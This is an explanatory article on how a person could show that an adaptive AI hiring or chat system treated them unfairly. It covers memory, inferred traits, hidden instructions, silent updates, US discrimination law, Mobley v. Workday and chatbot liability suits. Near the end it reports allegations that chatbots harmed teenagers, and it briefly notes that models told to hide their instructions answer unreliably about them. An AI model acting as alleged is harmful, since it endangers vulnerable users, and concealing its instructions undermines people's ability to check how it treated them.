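# How an individual can show that an adaptive AI system treated them unfairly

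## Why is unfair treatment hard to show when an AI system remembers and changes?

How an adaptive AI system treats a person depends on stored information about that person and on updates over time. Chatbots that keep notes on their users are the most familiar kind, and job platforms have begun to build similar assistants. Discrimination law in the United States and Europe covers many of the decisions such systems make. It forbids employers and many other organisations from treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability. But the person who complains usually has to present some evidence first, and adaptive systems make that evidence scarce.

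Some of the difficulty exists even when a system doesn't remember or change. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a bank whose website automatically rejects a loan application. The customer does not see why, and cannot see whether the bank rejects a larger share of women than of men. Still, if the bank uses one fixed scoring program, a second applicant can submit the same facts and compare results. With an adaptive system, two people may never deal with the same version, and the version that caused the harm may no longer exist.

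Ana, an invented job seeker aged 52, uses a job platform whose assistant talks with her about her search and also recommends candidates to employers. She once mentioned in passing that she has arthritis, and the assistant stored the remark. In March the platform updates the assistant, and it then stops recommending her.

Real platforms have most of these parts. The job site Indeed runs one AI agent for job seekers, Career Scout, which learns about their skills, commute, schedule and pay, and another for employers, Talent Scout (Indeed, 2025). At its FutureWorks conference, Indeed told employers that what it learns from job seekers improves the matches it delivers to employers (Indeed, 2025). The arthritis is only part of Ana's story. In October 2026, LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant 2, which remembers how recruiters hire. More than 20,000 companies were already using LinkedIn's hiring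 agents, and the company said that existing English-language customers would get the new version automatically from November.

### What goes into one output

Say a recruiter asks Ana's platform for ten bookkeepers. Whether Ana's name appears depends on the request, her saved memories, her past conversations, traits the system has inferred, hidden instructions, the model version and chance.

The request is the text that someone types. Ana writes it herself when she asks for vacancies, but she never learns the wording of a recruiter's request for candidates.

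Memory is information about a user that the system stores and uses in later responses or decisions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories from chat history. A saved memory is a separate note, such as "has arthritis", that can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. With chat history, the system searches past conversations for relevant material and uses it in the new answer. A background process now creates much of this memory. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes how the process synthesizes an up-to-date memory from many past chats without the user asking it to remember anything.

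Ana's profile may also include facts she never stated. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), researchers instructed a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind these assistants, to read a user's messages and list every stable personal attribute it could find, each with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The instruction encouraged guesses, with scores of 0.1 to 0.29 for "very speculative but plausible" ones. An assistant could infer Ana's age in this way from a graduation year or a turn of phrase and add it to her profile. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews earlier studies that found stereotypes about race, gender, age and disability in answers that models had adjusted to a user's inferred background. Users may not know that a model has inferred their background or adjusted its answers to it.

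Hidden instructions, or system prompts, are text that companies place ahead of the user's words and that takes precedence over them. Most platforms keep them secret and tell the model to do the same, according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026). The developer, which builds the system, writes some of them, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people, adds its own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's output depends on where a fact about a person appears. Six commercial models received descriptors of 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the hidden instructions and sometimes in the user's message. All six produced more biased descriptions of the groups when the descriptor was in the hidden instructions. In 40 scenarios about allocating resources, hidden placement could also push the models' rankings further from the baseline. So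 if Ana's platform copies stored notes into its hidden instructions, "has arthritis" may affect the output differently than it would in her own message.

The model version is the particular model, instructions and settings in use at a given moment. It can change without notice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates among the reasons why identical requests to commercial models bring different answers, and *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) notes that default settings may also change over time. Even careful outsiders cannot always tell which version they are using. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) tested six commercial models with 200 calls each on 1 September 2026, but had to record the default sampling settings as unknown. One provider identified its model only as "mistral-large-latest", which does not specify a version.

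Chance enters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each by weighted lottery. The model gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the lottery favours the top score. Suppose one token settles whether Ana makes the list, and "include" scores 2 while "skip" scores 1. She makes the list 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at temperatures close to zero. Her chance of inclusion therefore changes with a setting unrelated to her.

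Turning off random sampling does not remove all the variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the intended randomness of sampling from unintended fluctuations in the scores themselves between identical requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of these fluctuations to server load. The server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, the order can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are normally tiny and would matter to Ana only in a close call, when the number of other people using the service at that moment could decide the outcome.

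*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) puts the core of this in one expression, $p(o \mid q, C(u,x,q))$. It is the probability of an output $o$, given a request $q$ and the material $C$ that the system assembles from what it holds about user $u$ in a domain $x$, such as jobs. Hidden instructions $s$ and the model version $v$ can be added:

$$p_v\big(o \mid q,\, s,\, C(u,x,q)\big)$$

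Because $C$ depends on $q$, the system may assemble different material when Ana asks the assistant what it knows about her than when a recruiter asks for bookkeepers. Even a truthful answer to her question would not tell her what went into the shortlist.

### The four things a person must show

Ana has to show four things: that the system treated her worse, whom it treated better, what the difference was based on, and whose system it was. The first three follow from the legal idea of discrimination. In the case law that Zuiderveen Borgesius sets out, the European Court of Human Rights looks for a difference in treatment between people in relevantly similar situations, based on an identifiable characteristic. The fourth is a practical requirement, because she needs someone to address her complaint to.

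The comparison Ana needs depends on the type of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and its closest equivalent in European law is direct discrimination. To show it, Ana needs a comparator, a real or hypothetical person in the same position who lacks the characteristic, such as a bookkeeper with her experience who is 35 or has no arthritis. Disparate impact means a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. Its closest European equivalent is indirect discrimination. To show it, Ana would compare groups, for instance the share of applicants over 50 whom the assistant recommends with the share of younger ones. For both types, she first needs to establish a prima facie case, which is enough initial evidence that the other side must answer it.

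### How adaptation weakens each showing

Personalization, which means adjusting outputs to what the system knows or infers about the user, weakens a claim of worse treatment because the product is meant to give different users different answers. OpenAI illustrates its memory with pairs of answers to the same question. One user planning a trip to Singapore gets a generic tour, while another gets wildlife parks and quiet restaurants, and nobody would say the first user was treated unfairly. The operator of Ana's platform can likewise reply that she gets fewer openings because she asked for a short commute. To rebut this, Ana has to show that she would have wanted the openings she missed, which she never saw.

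Memory most weakens the use of a comparator, a similar person who was treated better. Ana can find a 35-year-old bookkeeper with the same qualifications, but not one who has had the same two years of conversations with the assistant. If the assistant recommends the younger woman, the platform can point to any of the many other differences between their histories as the reason.

Memory also makes the cause of a decision harder to identify. The note about arthritis looks like proof of the cause, and some evidence supports that reading. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models a request and a stored preference, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the right answer was to ignore it, human annotators were correct 86% of the time and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, 12%. Stored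 details do influence answers to which they are irrelevant. However, the study tested everyday preferences, such as a taste for strongly rhythmic music when the user wants help falling asleep, and not hiring decisions.

Other results, however, suggest that AI systems often fail to act on what they remember. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 memory systems on 1,000 facts and preferences of invented users. A "Know" test asked for each fact directly, and an "Act" test set a task where the fact ought to change the answer, as a pollen allergy should affect the plan for a spring picnic. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall, and health and therapy matters scored lowest. Systems also often failed to retain passing remarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of facts that users had stated outright, but 49.0% of those they had mentioned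 while asking for something else, as Ana did with her arthritis. The study measured helpful uses of memory, and harmful ones may follow another pattern. Still, a note in Ana's file proves only that the system held the information, not that it affected the shortlist.

The cause may even be something the system remembers about someone else. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) studies hiring assistants that work out, over many sessions, which of a recruiter's requirements are strict and which are flexible. Some clients have requirements they shouldn't have. Recruitment agency staff interviewed for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) described customers who did not want candidates close to retirement age. An assistant that learned this preference from a recruiter's choices could drop Ana because of her age. The arthritis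 would play no part, and her own file would not show the reason.

An update can make unfair treatment easier to show in one way and harder in others. Ana can compare her treatment before and after the March change, because the system treated her differently although she was the same person with the same history. But an update rarely changes only one thing. It may bring a new model, new instructions and a new way of condensing memories on the same day, and only one of these may have affected how she was treated. The old version may also be gone, so nobody can repeat the February request on it. Updates also don't reach everyone at once. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's memory system in April 2024, April 2025 and June 2026, and the last change went first to paying users in the United States. Two people who asked the same thing on the same afternoon that June could have been using different memory systems.

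Ana can name the platform she uses, but if that platform rents its model from a developer, she cannot say which company's change harmed her. The developer may have changed the model in March, or the platform, as the deployer, may have rewritten its own instructions, and either company can suspect the other. Neumann and colleagues found that, depending on how the supply chain is arranged, no single party may be well placed to understand all the instructions behind an answer.

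### What Ana can and cannot see

Ana can see her profile, her messages from employers and the date when they stopped. Indeed says users of Career Scout can reread their chats, so Ana probably can too. If the platform offers controls like ChatGPT's, she can also open a summary of what it remembers and, under some answers, a list of the sources that contributed. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the list may not show every factor behind a response. Memory also changes as new chats come in, so what Ana sees in May might differ from what the system held in March. If she deletes the note about her arthritis, she may destroy evidence, because OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories, but only for up to 30 days.

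Ana cannot see the recruiter's request, the shortlist or the people on it. She also cannot see the inferred traits, hidden instructions, model version or temperature setting. Asking the assistant for its instructions is little help, because models instructed to conceal them give unreliable answers. The best single piece of evidence would be a log of the system's inputs and outputs, with the time and model version for each. If one exists, the platform or its supplier has it. In an American lawsuit, she might obtain it through discovery, the stage in which each side can be made to hand over evidence.

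Without the log, Ana or someone helping her can test the system from outside. A counterfactual test runs the same request with only the characteristic, or a signal of it, changed, for example with and without the arthritis in Ana's profile. A sock-puppet audit uses accounts for invented users that differ in controlled ways. Such audits matter here because real users already get different answers to the same question. Neither method exactly recreates Ana's own history.

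### Three different complaints

Ana may feel a single grievance, but it could be any of three complaints, and they need different evidence.

In a discrimination complaint, she claims that she lost recommendations because of her age or a disability, or that the assistant's methods disadvantage older or disabled applicants as a group. She needs to make all four showings, and the link to a protected characteristic is the hardest to show.

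She may also have suffered some other harm that she can show without a comparator. The stored note may be false, because it was her mother who had arthritis. Or the platform may have used a remark from a private coaching chat in employers' searches without telling her. The platform could not defend itself by showing that it mishandled everyone's health information equally. She still has to show what the platform did with the information and, if she wants compensation for lost work, connect that to the missing recommendations.

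The last possibility is that the decision was arbitrary, meaning that it depended on something that should not matter, such as wording or random sampling. If "bookkeeper, 20 years" gets Ana onto the list and "20 years of bookkeeping" does not, the system has a fault, but the fault may have nothing to do with her age. Such noise is not discrimination if it affects everyone equally, but it could become disparate impact if it affected one group more, for example if long careers with gaps produced more borderline cases.

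Ana should be careful about using the same evidence to claim both discrimination and arbitrariness. Suppose she repeats a search and her name appears in four results out of ten. That helps her argue that the platform's decisions are arbitrary. But it also lets the platform answer any discrimination claim based on a single missing recommendation by saying she was unlucky that day. The platform would find it harder to blame bad luck for a silence that has lasted since March.

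## What must a person prove in an American court?

Ana would sue under the federal laws that also govern human recruiters, because no federal statute creates a claim specifically for AI. These laws are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990.

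Before suing under any of them, she must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces them. In most states she has 300 days from the act she complains of, and in the rest she has 180. If the recommendations stopped in March, her time runs out around the end of the year at the latest. She can sue even if the agency doesn't agree with her. Derek Mobley, who brought the leading American case on AI hiring, filed a charge in June 2021, and the EEOC dismissed it in November 2022, according to Mealey's, in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued the software company Workday three months after the dismissal.

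### Disparate treatment and the problem of intent

Direct evidence of disparate treatment is rare but powerful. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. If the instructions of Ana's platform contained a rule like that, it would nearly decide her case.

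Without such a rule, she would rely on circumstantial evidence, which courts usually organise using the steps from the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*. McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic. When it later advertised for mechanics, Green applied and the company rejected him, citing his part in protests against it.

The worker must first make a prima facie case. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Mobley's case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists what the worker must show. She must belong to a protected group, have been qualified and have suffered an adverse decision, and either similar people outside the group fared better or other circumstances suggest discrimination. Ana can prove her age and qualifications from her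 own papers. She can show the adverse decision only indirectly, by showing that employers stopped messaging her. A younger bookkeeper whom the assistant recommended for the same vacancies would be her comparator. If she can't find one, she has to rely on other circumstances, such as a silence that began with the March update.

The company must then produce some evidence of a lawful reason, but it does not have to persuade the court at this point. Ana's platform might say that she asked for a short commute. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the reason must be specific enough for the worker to contest. "The model ranked her lower" probably fails that test, since it restates the decision without explaining it.

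Finally, Ana must persuade the judge or jury that the stated reason is a pretext. She could show that the platform also failed to recommend her for jobs near her home, or that it gave one explanation in April and another in June. A log showing that her commute setting had no effect on the ranking would be stronger evidence. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), jurors who disbelieve the company's reason may infer discrimination but don't have to.

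Under Title VII, a worker can establish a violation by showing that race or sex was one motivating factor among several. For an age claim, she has had to prove since *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that the employer would not have made the decision but for her age. So if the assistant marked Ana down for her age but would have rejected her anyway because of her commute, she loses the age claim.

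Proving intent is the largest obstacle when software makes the selection. In July 2024, Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional race and age discrimination. She accepted that he had plausibly alleged he was qualified, and that Workday's tools could detect his race and age from his 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. But he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Under the appeals court decisions that bind her, knowing that a policy will hurt a protected group is not enough to show intent. She left him free to bring the claims again if discovery produced evidence of intent.

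A correlation with age does not prove intent either. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer who acts on some feature other than age does not commit disparate treatment under the age law, even if that feature is more common among older workers. If an assistant had learned to avoid people with long careers, it would hurt Ana because of something closely tied to her age, but the platform could still deny treating her worse because she is 52.

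### Disparate impact and the need for group figures

A claimant who proves disparate impact does not have to prove intent. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. White employees without diplomas were already doing those jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful whatever the company had intended. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

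The claimant has to show a significant disparity between groups, name the specific practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. Ana's history alone can't establish any of this. She needs to know how many people in each group the system considered and how many it recommended. She also needs a way to separate the system's effect from that of recruiters, who may reject older candidates even without the system.

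Naming the practice looks difficult when memory, hidden instructions and a model all contribute to a shortlist. But the 1991 law has an exception that lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Ana could argue that the assistant qualifies. The platform might answer that its engineers can switch off memory and test the rest. If they can, she would have to say which part caused the harm.

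If the claimant proves the disparity and its cause, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A bookkeeping test might meet that standard, but an employer using a score that rewards similarity to current staff needs evidence that similar people do the job better. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by identifying an alternative that serves the same need with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. For software, the alternative could be a different set of inputs or a retrained model. An individual can suggest one, but usually needs an expert with access to the system to show that it would work as well.

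Those are the Title VII rules, but different rules apply to Ana's claims. Against an age claim, the employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier than proving business necessity, and the employer need not adopt a less harmful alternative. The disability law is easier for a single claimant to use. It prohibits selection criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability" unless they are job-related and necessary, so Ana could challenge a criterion that excluded her without first counting how many other people with arthritis it excluded. She would have to show that her arthritis substantially limits a major life activity, which is the law's definition of a disability. The law also protects someone whom an employer wrongly regards as impaired, which matters if the note in her profile was about her mother.

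### A worked example of a disparity

Suppose discovery shows that a screening tool advanced 100 of 200 men and 35 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, and the selection ratio is

$$\frac{0.35}{0.50} = 0.70$$

Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80), such as 0.70, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so courts also look at statistical significance. Let $p$ be the selection rate for everyone together, which is 135 out of 300, or 0.45. If sex made no difference, the gap between the two rates would still vary by chance, with a standard error of

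$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{100}\right)} = \sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times 0.015} \approx 0.061$$

The observed gap of 0.15 is about 2.5 times that size, so $z \approx 2.5$. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. In 1977 the Supreme Court wrote that differences of more than two or three standard deviations make chance a suspect explanation, and lower courts often use two standard deviations as the threshold.

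With other numbers of applicants, the ratio and the significance test can disagree:

| Men advanced | Women advanced | Selection ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.1 |
| 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 of 20,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 8.2 |

A small employer with the figures in the top row fails the four-fifths guideline, although chance could easily explain the gap. The large platform in the bottom row passes with a gap that chance almost certainly did not produce. The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding which practices deserve a closer look. A ratio below 0.80 doesn't establish that a practice is illegal, because the employer can still justify it, and a ratio above 0.80 doesn't protect the employer.

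The two figures also do not show why the rates differ. If the women who applied had less relevant experience, the fair comparison would be between men and women with similar experience. At the men's rate, the tool would have advanced 50 women instead of 35, but the figures do not show which of the 65 rejected women would have advanced.

The guideline covers race, sex and ethnic groups, not age or disability, so Ana could use its arithmetic only by analogy. It also rests on agency rules that the current administration opposes. An executive order of April 2025 told the Attorney General to list regulations that impose disparate-impact liability, along with steps to amend or repeal them. Repealing the four-fifths guideline would remove a convenient benchmark, but plaintiffs could still bring the claim, which Congress put in the statute, and use the significance test, which comes from statistics.

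### Mobley v. Workday: one man's rejections

Mobley is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that ran on Workday's platform, and got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where the stated requirements matched the work he was already doing as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

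The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to try again. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the court found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that the complaint did not make clear whose use of the tools was allegedly discriminatory.

In July 2024, Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims in Mobley's second complaint proceed because its details together made them plausible. Workday was the common factor in his rejections, so she compared them to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants with his characteristics. The overnight rejection emails suggested that nobody had read his applications. He also alleged that Workday trained its tools on biased data, and cited research on bias in hiring algorithms. She contrasted his case with that of an Uber driver, Liu, who had asked a court to infer a disparity from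 a single termination.

This is only somewhat encouraging for an individual, because a complaint needs only to be plausible, and the judge assumes for the moment that its factual claims are true. A zero success rate is also weak evidence of discrimination until someone knows how other applicants did. Ana has less to put in a complaint than Mobley had, because she doesn't know how many shortlists the assistant considered her for and has no timestamped rejection emails.

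### Can the software company be the defendant?

Judge Lin held that when employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, the company that performs it can be liable as their agent. Workday had argued that it only sells software and that the discrimination laws cover employers, but the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. A spreadsheet maker would not be liable as an agent even if an employer used its program to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

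At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers using it don't know. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know. The judge concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

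The opposing argument is that Workday is an independent contractor, not an agent, because an agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, and employers can neither inspect nor supervise Workday's ranking rules. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that what matters is the right to control, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang also argues that the theory doesn't depend on the EEOC's support, which it no longer has, because the word "agent" in the statute carries its ordinary common-law meaning. Workday's broader objection is that its customers control their own hiring. If the evidence shows that recruiters ignored the scores and made their own decisions, the legal theory will not help Mobley much.

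Ana's platform may also be covered as an employment agency, which the statutes define as a business that regularly finds workers for employers. Judge Lin rejected that label for Workday because Mobley found the vacancies himself and Workday only screened him. Ana's assistant is much closer to an agency because it proposes candidates to recruiters who have never heard of them. The label might still be of limited use to her, since Workday argued that people cannot bring disparate impact claims against employment agencies under Title VII or the disability law, and Judge Lin did not need to decide the point.

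### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 the age claim became a collective action, which includes only people who choose to join. An ordinary class action for damages includes everyone in the defined group unless they opt out. Judge Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required only that Mobley make substantial allegations that the members were similarly situated. Four other applicants over 40 had sworn that they too had made hundreds of applications through Workday and failed nearly every time. She held that the members shared the question of whether Workday's AI recommendations had a disparate impact on people over 40.

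Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants. The judge pointed to Workday's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also argued that members differed in their qualifications and rejection rates, and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge found that neither objection justified keeping applicants from learning about the case. Preliminary certification meant that people would be sent a notice inviting them to join, but it did not decide whether the tools discriminate. According to Chang, Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to cover two features from HiredScore, a company that Workday had bought.

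The next dispute was whether job applicants like Mobley could bring the age claim at all. The appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had held that applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age law. Workday also argued that Congress had failed to pass amendments that would have covered applicants. On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin ruled against Workday, the trade publication HR Dive (2026) reported. She gave little weight to the failed amendments and found the EEOC's longstanding view, that the law does cover applicants, persuasive. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, supports the result because an employment discrimination law would miss much of its purpose if nobody could challenge a discriminatory hiring policy. Still, one trial judge's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. If Ana lived in Chicago or Atlanta, those appeals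 decisions would block a federal age claim based on impact, and she would have to prove intent or rely on a state law.

Workday asked to appeal the ruling immediately. Judge Lin refused in July 2026 because an appeal at that stage would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

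Two rulings on 22 June 2026 widened the case. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act survived, including those of people who live outside the state. Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and under the state's case law an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. Many AI companies are based in California, so the reasoning could help applicants across the country.

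The other ruling concerned Jill Hughes, a plaintiff who has asthma and survived cancer. In March the judge had dismissed her disability claim because the complaint didn't explain how a screening tool could disadvantage her. The judge let the claim proceed after a new version alleged that such tools can detect medical leave and work patterns typical of treatment and recovery, and use them as signs of poor health. Hughes had to explain plausibly how the system could have detected her condition. Ana could do this more easily, because her assistant stored the word "arthritis". In the same decision the judge dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim and struck out a theory about Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

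### What nobody has proved about Workday

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes, according to a report by Dayton's BIN 1340 based on a Reuters story (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so reproduces old biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess job qualifications, not protected characteristics.

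Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, and the other asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday disputes nearly every element of a disparate impact claim.

Workday says that the data from discovery contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. If that is right, nobody can yet calculate a selection ratio for people over 40, and the age claim depends on that figure to show a disparity. Graduation years might serve as a rough substitute for ages.

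The plaintiffs challenge three features as the specific practice: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which scores how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which brings up past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to use them. If so, a disparity in one feature would prove nothing about the others.

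On causation, Workday says that the expert declined to give an opinion, and that for most members "there is no evidence" that any feature scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is Workday's most interesting argument, because it uses the employers without the features as a control group. But people joined the lawsuit because they had been turned down, so their declarations would contain many rejections whether or not the features did any harm. A useful test would compare success rates for older and younger applicants, with the features on and off.

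These are one side's arguments, and Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After almost four years, no court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants, or that they kept Mobley from getting a job. Workday's internal bias tests might have helped to show whether the tools disadvantage these groups, but in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects those tests, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

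### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While Mobley's case moved forward, the federal government withdrew its support for the disparate-impact theory behind it. The EEOC had sided with him in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In January 2025 the agency took down its 2023 guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding.

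The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also removed the "effects test" for neutral lending practices from its Regulation B, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and had recognised the test for decades. A lender still commits disparate treatment if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking factor as a substitute for race, but a borrower whom a scoring model disadvantages without anyone intending it is now in a much weaker position.

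The administration argues that disparate impact liability punishes companies that treated everyone alike. To avoid it, the administration says, companies count people by race and adjust their decisions to even out the numbers, which is itself unequal treatment. Defenders reply that the law already permits any practice the employer can justify, however uneven the results. They also point out that intent is often impossible to prove. This second argument is especially strong for AI, because a model can learn from past decisions to avoid older applicants without anyone intending it, and its owner may never check.

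The retreat's effect on an individual depends on where the right to sue comes from. Title VII contains the disparate impact claim in its text, so an executive order cannot remove it, and Chang notes that the Title VI repeal doesn't affect it either. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and no agency can reverse that reading. Under Title VI, however, private individuals have been unable to enforce the impact rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so in federally funded programmes they depended on agencies that have now given up disparate impact enforcement. The law is least certain in lending, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute itself covers disparate impact. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a borrower may still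 argue that the statute covers such claims, but the lender will cite the new rule as evidence that it doesn't.

State law has become more important as a result. California allows disparate impact claims under its own employment statute, as the June ruling in *Mobley* illustrates. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Colorado has also legislated on AI discrimination. But even where the claim survives, individuals have lost the help of the EEOC, which could investigate an employer and demand records before any lawsuit began. A private claimant must first write a complaint good enough to reach discovery.

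### Claims that need no protected characteristic

In a contract claim, a person has to show what the company promised, that it broke the promise, and what she lost as a result.

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* tests this approach. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and his health plan stopped paying for his nursing care after a few weeks. His family paid for it for about a year, until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023. They alleged that the insurer had used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, to override doctors' judgements. They also alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That figure doesn't measure the program's error rate, because by the plaintiffs' own account very few patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases may be more likely to. UnitedHealth says that the tool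 only informs care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The insurer had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions. If software made them instead, the company may have broken its promise, even if the software was accurate. The plaintiffs still have to prove how the company used the tool, and most of the evidence is in the company's files.

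An injured person can sue for negligence or product liability. For negligence, she must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For product liability, she must prove that a defective design or a missing warning caused it. Families of teenagers who died by suicide have brought both kinds of claim against chatbot companies, using saved conversations as their central evidence.

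Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her complaint quoted his exchanges with a chatbot at length. The company argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas in its conversations. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

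After their 16-year-old son Adam died in April 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI in a California court that August. Their complaint used the logs to quote what the chatbot had told Adam and to allege that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. It also alleged that the product's memory was part of its defective design because stored personal details deepened his dependence on it. In a later version of the complaint, the parents alleged that OpenAI had loosened its instructions for conversations about suicide before Adam died, so the model version is also at issue.

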